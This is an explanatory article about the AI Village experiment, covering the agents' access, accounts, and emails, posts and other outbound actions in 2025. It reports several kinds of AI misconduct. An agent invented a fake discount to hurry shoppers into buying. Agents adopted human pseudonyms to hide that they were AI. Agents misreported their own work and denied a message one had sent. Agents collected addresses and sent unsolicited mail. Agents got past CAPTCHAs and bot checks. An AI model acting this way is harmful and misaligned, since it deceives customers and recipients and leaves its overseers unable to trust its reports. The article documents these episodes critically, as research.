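# Emails, posts and other outbound actions by the agents in the AI Village experiment

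## What the AI Village is and how its agents work

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from competing companies, each with its own computer and internet connection, spend days or weeks on goals such as raising money for charity, running a shop or organising an event. It has run on weekdays since April 2025, and anyone can watch it live or replay past days on its website. The models work as agents. A program called scaffolding shows the model its situation, carries out the action the model picks, shows it the result and prompts it for the next action. Since the agents can send email, post publicly and comment on other people's code, some of their work reaches people who never agreed to take part. These outbound actions have brought in donations and newsletter subscribers, but some recipients have considered them spam.

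### Who runs the Village, and why

Sage, a US charity, runs the Village through AI Digest, a project that explains and demonstrates what AI systems can do. In June 2025 the team had three members: Adam Binksmith, Sage's director; Zak Miller, who led work on the Village; and Shoshannah Tekofsky, who has since written most of the organisers' published analysis of it.

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, who pitched it to Sage in August 2024. Kokotajlo compared it to a row of pictures that successive versions of an image generator make from the same prompt. Anyone can see the progress in those pictures, while a table of scores interests few people. A standing group of agents could make progress in autonomous work visible in the same way. Kokotajlo conceded that AI companies might learn from the Village how to build more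 capable agents faster, but judged that public understanding was worth that risk.

Kokotajlo also gave $100,000 and advises the project. AI Digest's June 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, lists other funders. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had given AI Digest $550,000 the year before. The Foresight Institute expected to add $100,000 specifically for the Village, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had made two small grants. Joel Becker, who works on evaluating AI systems, directed $71,700 to the project through the funding platform Manifund. In June 2026, computing and infrastructure for the agents cost on the order of $10,000 a month.

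In that appeal AI Digest describes its purpose as public education, mainly for policy professionals and members of the public interested in AI. The case for the project as research rests on the limits of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Tekofsky points out in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions. They reveal little about what a model does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity". Becker thought that the organisers and their funders undersold the project's research value and should treat it first of all as science. Both purposes required the agents to work on the real internet, which brought them into contact with strangers.

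### The loop

*How the AI Village works*, a set of questions and answers by Binksmith from June 2026, describes the prompt that the Village's server sends to the model. The prompt starts with the system prompt, written by the organisers, which describes the agent's situation and tools and repeats the current goal. The agent's memory comes next and consists of notes the agent wrote earlier. The prompt ends with recent events: new messages from other agents in the group chat, the agent's own latest actions, and the reasoning it produced alongside them.

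The model responds in a fixed format that selects one tool, for example to type text, click a point on the screen, run a command or post a message in the chat. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and includes it in a new prompt. This cycle repeats for as long as the Village runs that day.

Sending an email through a web page therefore takes several turns, in which the agent opens the mail program, fills in an address, types the text and clicks the send button. The server handles that last click like any other, so any restraint the agent shows toward strangers has to come from the model, its prompt, or something the organisers add to the loop.

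The scaffolding is nearly the same for all agents. The Gemini models get a few extra reminders about clicking, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, uses only typed commands.

### Memory and the group chat

Hours of clicks and screenshots would fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. So after every 40 actions or so, the scaffolding encourages the agent to "consolidate" by choosing what to keep from the current session and writing it down. The server appends the note to the agent's existing memory and starts a fresh session. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to condense it. The memory carries over from one goal to the next for months.

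Agents lose information this way. According to Binksmith, an agent will sometimes leave its Twitter account out of its notes and never tweet again. Agents can recover some of what they lose with a search tool, which takes a question about a range of dates and has another AI model answer it from the chat transcript for that period.

Christine Kozobarich argues in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an August 2026 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, that compressing an agent's memory keeps its conclusions but removes the doubts attached to them. This may be a worse problem than outright forgetting. One of her examples comes from a game in which the agents built a role-playing game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip a reference to an egg into the code. The agents voted out a colleague that had actually suffered a technical failure. An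 organiser told them so the next day, and they acknowledged the explanation but let the vote stand. One of them later wrote in its memory that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues", and every later session of that agent began from that sentence. The same can happen to a claim about a charity or a customer, which the agent can then repeat in its next email.

Agents pick up errors from one another in the group chat. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 noticed. Sonnet denied writing the message, even after another agent produced timestamped logs. Some agents could not find the message. Opus 4.5 had been right, but by the end it was apologising for "amplifying unverified information". So when an agent checks a fact with other agents before writing to an outsider, the check may not be reliable.

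By mid-2026 the organisers usually split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the other models, so they could watch the newest models without interference from the older ones.

### Goals, and how seldom the organisers step in

The organisers set each goal by posting a kickoff message in the chat. In 2025 a goal lasted one to four weeks; by mid-2026 a new one usually started each Monday. Some goals have the agents work together, some have them compete, and occasionally the agents choose what to do. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) records that for a week in October 2025 the entire instruction was essentially an invitation to pick a project, alone or with others.

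After that the organisers send the agents few messages. Binksmith says they usually send one to four steering messages in a week of 20 running hours. The team writes to the agents when the software breaks, when the agents are confused about something nobody has explained to them, and sometimes when they have drifted far from the goal, though it often lets them drift to see where they end up. Kozobarich also describes an automatic nudge for agents that sit idle.

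Viewers once had far more influence on the agents than the organisers did. In the first months, anyone watching the website could write in the agents' chat. Some viewers helped agents that were stuck, some gave them new tasks, and a few trolled them. The models of spring 2025 used computers so poorly that they needed the help. Later models could manage alone, and the organisers closed the chat to viewers to see what agents would do unprompted. Tekofsky says this happened midway through a contest between merchandise shops that ran from 26 June to mid-July 2025, while Binksmith says the chat was open from April to August.

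Before that date, the idea for an email or a tweet may have come from a viewer. The agents' later plans were, in Binksmith's words, "probably their own invention". People and outside agents can still email them, although the agents often leave their mail unread.

### Growth

The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. The organisers have since lengthened the working day several times. They add new models as the leading companies release them, and they seldom retire old ones.

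| Period | Agents | Hours each weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The Village ran for 8 agent-hours (agents multiplied by hours) each weekday at the start and 216 in August 2026, a 27-fold increase in sixteen months. The later version of Binksmith's answers on the AI Village newsletter confirms the eight-hour day, from 9am to 5pm Pacific time. The organisers' post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which followed an OpenAI report of 26 August 2026, again gives 27 agents in the main Village, plus 11 in a side Village that is open to humans, so viewers can take part again, though not in the main experiment.

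A small team can't read everything that so many agents write. In June 2026, when the working day was half as long, Binksmith acknowledged that there was "a great deal we ourselves don't dig into or notice".

### The record, and how far to trust it

Visitors to the website can replay past sessions and see the chat, the agents' reasoning and their memories. The site's timeline also includes a short summary of each goal. As of November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, and AI Digest attached a warning to each that it might contain inaccuracies. In the summer of 2025, for example, the agents had to design a benchmark and test themselves on it. According to the summary of that goal, Claude Opus 4 quickly completed more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky reports that Opus 4 had done only a fraction of the tests it claimed.

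The notes to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the nearly complete export of the project's data that the organisers opened to researchers in June 2026, show how an error like that gets through. The models that write the summaries are given the agents' reports of their computer sessions, not the sessions themselves. Agents, especially older ones, misreport these sessions, so AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's narration "as a claim, not ground truth" and to check the screenshots.

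The dataset holds about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use, most of them with a screenshot. The organisers have removed passwords and keys, and have replaced a small number of screenshots that showed personal information. They have also withheld the exact prompts, which they may share separately with vetted researchers. Without the prompts, outbound actions are harder to explain, because an agent's decision to write to somebody depends partly on the exact text it was given. Researchers must apply for access and promise not to try to identify individuals or to train AI systems on the data without permission.

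The project's timeline counts every calendar day from 2 April 2025, including weekends, so 6 October 2025 is day 188. AI Digest, however, describes the count as skipping most weekends.

Most readers will know the Village from the organisers' own posts. The AI Village newsletter archive lists eleven between August 2025 and July 2026. Tekofsky and Binksmith have published much that reflects badly on their project, including cases of agents sending false claims to charities, which is a reason to believe them, but they choose which episodes to write about. Kozobarich comes closest to an outside observer, though she too has written a guest post for the newsletter. More independent work may follow. As of November 2026, AI Digest advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 on its *Interactive AI explainers* page for people who study the data, and MATS's *AI Village* research stream invites fellows of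 that training programme to analyse the data or run their own version of the Village.

### Existence proofs

Tekofsky calls the events of the Village "existence proofs" and distinguishes them from controlled measurements. An existence proof shows that something can happen by producing one case of it. If an agent in the Village invents a partnership and writes to a charity about it, then a model of that kind can do so in a setting of that kind. The Village provides little evidence of how often such a model would do so, because it runs one copy of most models and each copy has a single history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, filled its memory with reports of software faults during the shop contest and came to treat its next misclick as another fault. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have done the same. The agents also influence each other, so a strong model may look weak after spending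 a day on a weaker one's mistake.

Becker, a donor, raised the same worry, calling the effective sample size "tiny" and saying he did not know how far to trust the set-up to show what the models could do. The organisers have since made some effort on the second point by running an additional copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in different scaffolding, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence. This is an impression based on only two agents, but it counts against the idea that clumsy scaffolding causes most of the agents' problems.

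Agents' behaviour is also hard to compare over time because the models, system prompt, tools and memory system all changed between 2025 and 2026, often within weeks of each other. If agents write to fewer strangers than they did the month before, a new model may have better judgement, or the organisers may have told all the agents to stop. AI Digest therefore keeps a dated log of its changes to the scaffolding and asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about changes in behaviour.

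## Deciding what the agents can reach: computers, accounts and email

The organisers give each new agent a computer and several accounts, and these largely determine which strangers it can reach. Until late December 2025, the agents had no standing instruction against writing to people who had not contacted them first. So for most of the first nine months, the organisers' main decision about outbound actions was to give the agents a lot of access.

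### What each agent gets

Binksmith described this inventory in June 2026:

| Access | Who sets it up | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux computer on the open internet | Organisers | Browse, run commands, install any program |
| Google Workspace account | Organisers | Send and receive email, share documents, join other sites through "Sign in with Google" |
| GitHub account in the Village's organisation | Organisers | Store code, work on shared projects, comment on other people's |
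| Cloudflare token, shared through that organisation | Organisers | Publish websites that have databases |
| Twitter, Substack and Printful accounts | Some of the agents | Post publicly, write a newsletter, sell merchandise |

In a mid-2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith said that each computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server from the hosting company DigitalOcean. The team had added few special tools because it didn't want to interfere with the models' abilities. One tool let models other than Claude look up the exact position of a button, because the older ones kept missing it.

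An agent with a full computer can reach beyond the accounts in the table. In June 2026 a Gemini agent published a site on Hyphanet, a peer-to-peer network for anonymous publishing. AI Digest reports that it then created an identity there called "Florian_Apple" and began solving the puzzles that newcomers solve to announce themselves. The agent needed no account from the organisers for any of this.

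Google Workspace is the business version of Google's office software. Most agents use its Gmail through the ordinary web page, but the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 sends mail with a script that the organisers set up for it. The early agents often wrote Google Docs for one another when they could have posted the same text in the chat. Binksmith suspected that they did this because their prompt mentioned the Google accounts. After he pointed out this habit, the agents banned Google Docs and began writing files in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, but they could not share those files at all. Mentioning an email account in the prompt may likewise make an agent more likely to send email, though nobody has tested this.

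The agents also need these accounts to work with each other. Each computer has its own file system, so agents cannot open files saved on each other's computers. Instead, they share work through Google Drive, GitHub or long pastes into the chat. AI Digest (2025) records a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two and a half days to receive a single web page, which arrived through the chat in 24 pieces. Kozobarich adds that agents use their Google and GitHub accounts to leave essays, handoff notes and poems for later versions of themselves.

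GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, gave the agents trouble at first. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) describes their attempt, one day in October 2025, to add two spaces to a configuration file. None of them could produce working credentials, and the goal ended with the file unchanged after seven failed attempts. By June 2026 every agent had an account in the shared organisation. The agents' accounts have changed again since then. AI Digest's profile page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* shows that agent reviewing and merging code in November 2026 on GitLab, a rival service.

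To publish a website, the agents used to have to find a free service that would accept them. Static.app suspended their account immediately. Localtunnel lets the public reach a site that runs on an agent's own computer. The agents started with localtunnel when they built an online museum at the end of December 2025, and AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025* notes that they accidentally leaked IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, several times while working on it. Cloudflare hosts websites on its own servers, so an agent that publishes there does not have to open its own machine to visitors.

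### Accounts the agents opened, and the human helper

"Sign in with Google" lets an agent use sites the organisers never set up for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 476 followers on Twitter by August 2025, and one of its tweets had helped find the volunteer who hosted the agents' event in a San Francisco park. Printful prints and ships T-shirts and similar goods to order, so an agent can run a shop without holding stock. Substack, a newsletter service, lets agents email people who have chosen to subscribe. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers there in a week, by Tekofsky's account.

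Some tasks require a physical body or an account that only a person can open. On 15 August 2025 the organisers launched "human use", which let agents request a human helper. In the first request, recorded on AI Digest's *Holiday* page for that week, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked someone to photograph their surroundings and received a picture of a garden with yellow, pink and white flowers.

Agents could get a helper only when somebody was available. In October 2025 Grok 4, a model from xAI, could not post to Reddit and asked for a helper to do it. Nobody came, and the next day Zak Miller told the agents that there might not be any helpers.

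### Why the accounts are real

The organisers had to defend the agents' email accounts publicly after one agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you note at Christmas 2025. Willison (2025) criticised the experiment in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* and then published part of Binksmith's response. Binksmith said the team wanted to learn how well agents perform real-world tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an in-person event. Agents need some way to interact with the real world to attempt such tasks, so each one gets a Workspace account.

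That is a good reason for some contact with outsiders. It does not settle how much, and the organisers had narrower choices.

The organizers could have kept strangers out of the experiment and had people or other models play the charities and customers. Nobody outside would have received an unwanted message. But this would have turned the Village into another controlled test and made its best-known early results impossible. The agents raised $2,000 for charity from real donors, and 23 people sat in a park to hear their story.

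Limiting the agents' email to the Village would have interfered with more than outreach. Websites often confirm new accounts by email, as Twitter did when o3 joined. The volunteer who hosted the park event had offered to host it in an email to Claude.

The organisers could also have replaced Gmail's web page with a tool that sends a message in one step, much as the script does for DeepSeek-V3.2. Every message would then have passed through their software, where they could have capped the number of messages or checked the recipients. Tekofsky points out that an agent able to send mail through such a tool may still struggle with Gmail's buttons. The Village would have lost a test of ordinary computer use, and the agents would probably have sent mail faster.

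Google's *Set up email quarantine* describes a middle course, in which Workspace administrators hold outgoing messages until someone reviews them. With this setting, the organisers would still have seen everything the agents tried to send, and could have stopped any of it from arriving. The reviews would have taken staff time and slowed conversations, because a reply to a willing correspondent might have waited for hours.

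A team of three could probably have read the roughly 300 emails that the Claude agents attempted in two weeks of autumn 2025, about 30 per working day. A mail quarantine would not have caught tweets, web forms or messages from an account opened elsewhere, but of all these options it would have disrupted the experiment least. In April 2026 the organisers introduced their own form of review, the approval tool.

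The bluntest measure would have been to take away the agents' Workspace accounts. Willison at first preferred this, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail.

### How recipients learn that an AI is writing

An email from the Village comes from an agentvillage.org address that begins with the model's name. The model's name also appears as the sender, so the note Pike received was from "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". A notice at the foot of that email read, "You are interacting with an AI system." It also said that all conversations with the system are public by default and asked the reader not to share anything private. The notice helps a recipient decide whether to reply, but the unsolicited first message is already part of the Village's public record.

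The agents have not always wanted to be so open. While they were looking for an event venue in spring 2025, a viewer suggested that places might be ignoring them because an email signed "Claude 3.7 Sonnet" looks like spam. The agents decided to adopt pseudonyms. o3 became Olivia Zhao, with "Olivia" for the letter o and a Z that resembles a 3, and the others started calling it Olivia in the chat. No real venue replied. Since one viewer's suggestion was enough for the agents to drop their own names, the episode is a reason to put the disclosure where an agent cannot edit it.

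Willison objected to the model names for a different reason, and called the choice of name bad design. Several people had reacted to the Pike email with outrage that Anthropic, which makes Claude, would contact people in this way, but Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. Binksmith's response, as Willison quotes it, covers the email accounts and new instructions to the agents, but not this complaint.

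The complaint seems fair. The sender name "Claude Opus 4.5" identifies the model that wrote the message, but readers who recognize the name will connect it with Anthropic. The email did mention the AI Village under the signature, with a link, but that helps only those who read to the end and follow it up. The sender name could easily have included the project as well as the model.

On the Village's first anniversary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than this when it appealed for donations to Doctors Without Borders on the Effective Altruism Forum. It posted from an account labelled as a bot. In its first sentence it gave its name and explained that it belonged to a group of AI agents run by AI Digest, so readers could tell who was responsible for the post.

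### Barriers set by other companies

Many of the obstacles the agents faced in 2025 came from the websites they tried to use. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, which covers the first fundraiser, concluded that the internet is "at least somewhat hostile to agents". During that fundraiser, the agents divided the social media platforms among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. It tried to earn karma, the points users get for popular comments, so that it could later post on forums relevant to the campaign. Reddit suspended it for being a bot before it could post on them.

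CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep programs out, stopped some agents but not others. The models' own reluctance also kept agents off some platforms, and it varied from model to model. The Claude models in the first fundraiser refused to tick a box declaring "I am not a robot". In August 2025, o3 got through email verification and a series of Cloudflare's bot checks and opened a Twitter account. That same day, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reported an internal restriction against creating social media accounts, although Gemini had been tweeting in June.

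The next month the agents tried to recruit people for a survey experiment. They collected only 39 of the 126 responses they needed, and AI Digest attributes part of the shortfall to CAPTCHAs and platform errors.

The organisers sometimes helped the agents past these checks. AI Digest records that during a chess tournament in December 2025, Binksmith solved CAPTCHAs for GPT-5 to help it log in to the chess site Lichess. But the site's login emails never reached GPT-5, and it played no games that week.

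#### The password tweet

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost its Twitter account because of a problem with a different account. The organisers do not tell agents their Google passwords, because an agent would probably reveal one on the live stream. An agent that is logged out has to ask a person to log it back in, and its prompt includes a help-desk address for this. Locked-out agents filled the chat with requests, wrote to the help desk and got other agents to write as well.

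On 24 June 2025, Gemini could not get into its Google account, and its clicks were not registering. It tweeted at Google for support and included its password in the tweet. AI Digest's *Holiday* page for June reports that Twitter immediately suspended Gemini's Twitter account. Claude Opus 4 sent the help desk an urgent email. Gemini later explained that it had meant to prove that it owned the Google account and that Google was wrongly rejecting the password, and it called the tweet "a mistake born from frustration".

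It is unclear how Gemini got a password that the organisers say they withhold, or whether the one it posted was genuine. If it was genuine, withholding passwords failed to prevent the kind of leak the organisers feared. The policy may even have contributed to the leak, because Gemini could not log itself back in and looked for help in public.

#### How much the barriers explain

An agent's report that a website has blocked it is weak evidence by itself. The agents habitually blamed websites for their own misclicks, and in September 2025 they found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. They were also bad at outreach, and *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* calls the early agents "generally too inept to succeed" at it. They spent about two weeks looking for an event venue with an imaginary $2,000 budget, and in the autumn they sent most of their emails to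 addresses that did not exist.

Other companies' defences and the agents' own incompetence were therefore the main limits on the agents in 2025, because the organisers had set hardly any rules.

The defences still worked in 2026, when the agents were far more capable. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong during that year's fundraiser and was annoyed to learn that its writing did not look human. Agents instead aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, on sites built for agents. Claude Opus joined one such site, a blogging platform called ClawPrint with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Without limits on automated posting, one agent can evidently write nearly all the comments on a platform.

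The agents were able to use email as well. Some of their messages may have gone to spam folders, but no mail provider is known to have shut them out. This mattered most in October 2025, when they could not reach Reddit. As part of their goal to reduce global poverty, they had built a website that helped people check which benefits they could claim, and they planned to promote it on Reddit, with a separate template for each forum. Each time they tried to open Reddit, they saw the same notice that network security had blocked the request. In this case the agents were probably right about the cause, since several of them saw the notice on separate computers. One had gone to Reddit to register a throwaway account.

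After Reddit's defences blocked the agents' campaign there, Gemini 2.5 Pro called for an immediate switch to emailing charities. By the end of the day the agents had written to more than 50 organisations, with only three bounces recorded.

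## Setting goals that need strangers: fundraising, an event, shops and a survey in 2025

Between April and September 2025 the organisers set four goals that the agents could not reach without outsiders. A fundraiser needs donors, an event needs a venue and guests, a shop needs customers, and an experiment on people needs participants. The instructions did not mention email, Twitter or any particular person, but the organisers' choice of goal determined what kind of stranger would hear from the agents.

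### The first fundraiser

The first goal, set on 2 April 2025, was for the agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible for it. In the comments under Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), the organisers say that "make as much money as possible" was also a leading candidate. They dropped it because the agents had no bank accounts and would probably have leaked the details of any account on the live stream. Donors pay through the charity page, so the agents never had to handle the money.

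On the first day the agents picked Helen Keller International, which works to prevent blindness and malnutrition. They also collected for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the outreach. AI Digest credits it with setting up the agents' first donation page on JustGiving, opening a Twitter account and posting there regularly, answering the public's questions in an "ask me anything" session, and sending out a press release. It also posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations and careers to do as much good as possible. Among the other agents, GPT-4.1 started to create a Twitter account and gave up, o3 made images, and Reddit suspended o1 before it could promote anything.

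Apart from the press release, nearly all of this was broadcasting, which people could read or ignore. Claude also tried to email the donors, reasoning that thank-you emails lead to further donations. It had no donors' addresses and did not notice that this was a problem. It wrote a complete message in Gmail, then made up an address to send it to, and a human had to tell it that the address did not exist.

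The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, for a total of $1,984, the same total that AI Digest's timeline gives. The organisers' later posts round this to "$2,000" or "$2K".

Tekofsky said a year later that the main source of donations was people watching the agents' progress. At the time, viewers could write in the agents' chat, and not all of them helped. One asked for a four-day itinerary for a trip to Warsaw, and others inspired the agents to try to create a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. AI Digest had to introduce chat moderation earlier than planned.

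The $1,984 is therefore poor evidence that the agents could persuade strangers to give. It mostly reflects how much people enjoyed watching the first fundraiser of its kind. When the organisers repeated it in 2026 with far more capable agents and no viewers in the chat, it raised $510.

### An event for 100 people

The agents helped choose the second goal. When the organisers asked what they wanted to do next, they proposed an interactive story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers gently called this a slightly underwhelming project for a team of leading models. The agents then combined it with a suggestion from Twitter, and on 15 May Binksmith set the goal as "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". The agents could have written the story without contacting anyone, but for the celebration they had to look for a venue, a host and a hundred guests.

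#### The search for a venue

The agents were slow to contact anyone. Over 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through, sent four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had begun negotiating with one venue before it learned that the price was $7,500. The agents had no money, and o3 had invented their budget.

The agents next looked for free venues. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* mentions a suitable room at the Oakland public library, but the library closed at 5.30pm on Saturdays and they had planned the event for 7pm. When the library did not answer their emails, Opus 4 decided that somebody would have to phone. It recognised that the agents could not speak or listen on a phone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask them to call, while o3 insisted that it could handle the calls itself. A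 viewer offered to ring the library and then pointed out that the agents could book online. They still tried to open accounts with several internet phone services in case they needed to call other venues later.

The agents also approached Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California, that hosts many events for people who work on AI safety, but its staff refused. Someone from the venue wrote in the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village* that the booking was not a very good deal, but mainly that holding the event there "felt more fake" than holding it somewhere mainstream. The commenter wanted to see whether the agents could win over people who did not already know about such projects, and thought sympathetic volunteers were undermining the experiment.

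The organisers mostly agreed. They expected that agents without viewers in the chat would be very unlikely to approach Lighthaven, because nobody would suggest it. They also said that asking sympathetic people for help is a sensible strategy, and that seeing agents come up with it unaided would be informative. Both points seem right, but the first matters more for an experiment on what agents do to outsiders. If a viewer suggests a recipient, we learn little from the email about whom the agent would have chosen to contact.

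On 10 June Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues, pick a public park without seeking a permit, and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

#### The 93 people who did not exist

After the location was settled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and began tweeting about the event. Then o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had invented, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet apparently took this as an instruction to make a file, and created an empty one in Google Drive called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. Once the file existed, all four agents tried to recover the list's contents.

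They searched for four days, although viewers repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (digital fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there. Binksmith eventually wrote in the chat that no sign-ups had been lost, and that he thought one agent had made them up and the rest had then recorded them in memory.

According to Tekofsky, every agent spent more than eight hours looking for guests who did not exist. That was about a sixth of the 48 hours the goal ran, at two hours a day.

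The search continued even after humans plainly corrected the agents, because by then the agents had the list recorded in their memories as a fact. Kozobarich recounts a similar case in which agents spent a day looking for an invented document and took the humans' correction for gaslighting. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document existed, although the logs were evidence only of the search.

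The agents' attempts to rebuild the list came closer to affecting real people. Opus 4 collected addresses from its own mailbox, which gave it those of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same but added three venues, and o3 later included some San Francisco media outlets. None of them had asked for an invitation. An agent that believes it has lost a mailing list may replace it with whatever addresses it can find and treat those people as subscribers.

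#### What the humans did

Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody was coming. When Opus 4 finally checked the form, it found eight real sign-ups. The form had taken days to get working. The agents kept sharing broken links to it until viewers taught them to paste the address instead of typing it from memory.

The organisers supplied a person to stream the event but left the agents to find a host. Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up, and both agreed. By then Larissa Schiavo had answered one of Sonnet's tweets. She worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Schiavo explains in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she volunteered mostly out of curiosity, and partly because she thought it would be useful to have low-stakes examples of people cooperating with AI agents. She expected many others to ignore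 the request as spam.

Her account is one of the few detailed descriptions of what it was like to deal with the agents by email. Sonnet replied to her offer within 15 minutes, giving a place and time and promising a "comprehensive facilitation guide". When she did not answer at once, the agents listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE" and, after 17 minutes, considered an urgent follow-up. When she read this, she felt dread, but was also flattered to think that only she could save the event. She then sent three emails that afternoon, not realising that the agents had stopped running for the day, and got no reply. The guide never came, and the slides she was to read from reached her at 6.08pm on 18 June, less than an hour before the event started.

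In the park she used her own laptop, satellite internet connection and earphones. At the first vote on how the story should continue, the next slide made no sense, and she had to ask the agents in chat to fix it while the audience waited. Afterwards the agents tried to order her a pizza without a credit card. They were still trying when members of a running club, who knew nothing about the event, walked over and offered their leftover pizzas.

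AI Digest's recap puts attendance at 23, and the project's timeline puts it at about 25. Schiavo writes "20-odd" in one place and "25 or so" in another. The counts may differ only in whether they include Schiavo and the person running the stream. All of them are about a quarter of the agents' target. Most of the guests were interested in AI safety or knew Schiavo, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, though one guest said they had flown in from Austin, Texas.

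The event took place, and the agents wrote its story, publicised it and found its host. But they needed help. A viewer explained how to book a room, an organiser abandoned the venue search, and the host brought the equipment and part of the audience.

### Four competing shops

On 26 June the organisers had each agent open its own merchandise shop and announced that the most profitable shop would win. The agents now needed customers and were competing with each other for them. Around the same time, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that the agents might behave worse if they were trying to make money than they had while raising it for charity.

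Viewers misbehaved first, filling the chat with invented market news about a boom in squirrel merchandise, then Japanese bears, then goldfish. In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes that it immediately dropped its own design for a bear, as the only logical response to demand. The bear T-shirt eventually went on sale. The organisers closed the chat to viewers around this time but reopened it for a holiday on 16 July, which may be why their later accounts give different dates for the closure.

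The agents had no money for advertising, so they looked for places to promote their shops for free. o3 posted on Reddit, but an automatic moderator removed every attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed supposed influencers at "influencer.jp", but the domain was not real and the emails bounced. Claude Opus 4 found Telegraph, a publishing site that lets anyone post an article without confirming an email address, and published more than 25 articles there in quick succession.

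AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* quotes some of the headlines, including a claim that 47% of orders came between 5.42pm and 7.51pm and another of nine orders in an hour and a "mystery discount" that could end at any second. According to Opus 4, customers were getting an unexplained 38.5% off. Its rival o3 went through the checkout in Opus 4's shop, found no such discount and published an article saying so, which Opus 4 then presented as part of the mystery.

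The false discount may have begun as a mistake. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* traces it to prices that the agent had noticed but could not explain. Opus 4 also misread its sales page and thought it had about 40 orders when it had 24, so its sales statistics were also unreliable. But it used these guesses in advertising meant to hurry people into buying, and it continued after another agent had shown that the offer was not real. That fits the commenter's worry about commercial goals, although Claude agents later exaggerated just as freely for charity.

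When the contest ended, Binksmith looked up the actual figures in the agents' accounts and posted them in the chat, as AI Digest records:

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |
| Total | 44 | $979 | $255 |

The agents sold nearly $1,000 of merchandise. In their review of 2025, the organisers say the agents made $200 from it and elsewhere call this "$200 in sales", but that figure is much closer to the profit. o3 and Gemini filled twelve orders between them, but according to the timeline's summary of the contest, o3 had no sales and Gemini never listed a product. This error apparently comes from relying on what those two agents believed.

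Opus 4 won by a wide margin, but nobody has shown that its Telegraph articles brought in the buyers. Tekofsky notes that the Village's viewers were often its customers, and they could have found the shop without reading the articles.

After the contest, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. The agents had not understood that they had to select each size separately in Printful. One viewer had bought an extra-small shirt, the only size offered, and could not wear it. The agents spent much of the next two days fixing the problem, and at one point Opus 4's corrected shirt was available only in 5XL.

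Gemini, still blaming its misclicks on faulty software, published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph. The organisers point out in their notes to Gemini's account of the contest that it had first emailed their help desk and ignored the answer.

### An experiment on people

On 8 September the organisers gave the agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment with human subjects. People who take part in research have to rely on what the researcher tells them, including what will happen to their answers, much more than donors, guests and customers, who can see roughly what they are being asked for.

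The agents decided to study how an AI system's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes a 3 × 3 × 2 design, in which two features of what participants see have three versions each and a third has two. This gives 18 combinations, or conditions. With five scenarios for each condition, the agents would have had to write 90 different texts. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

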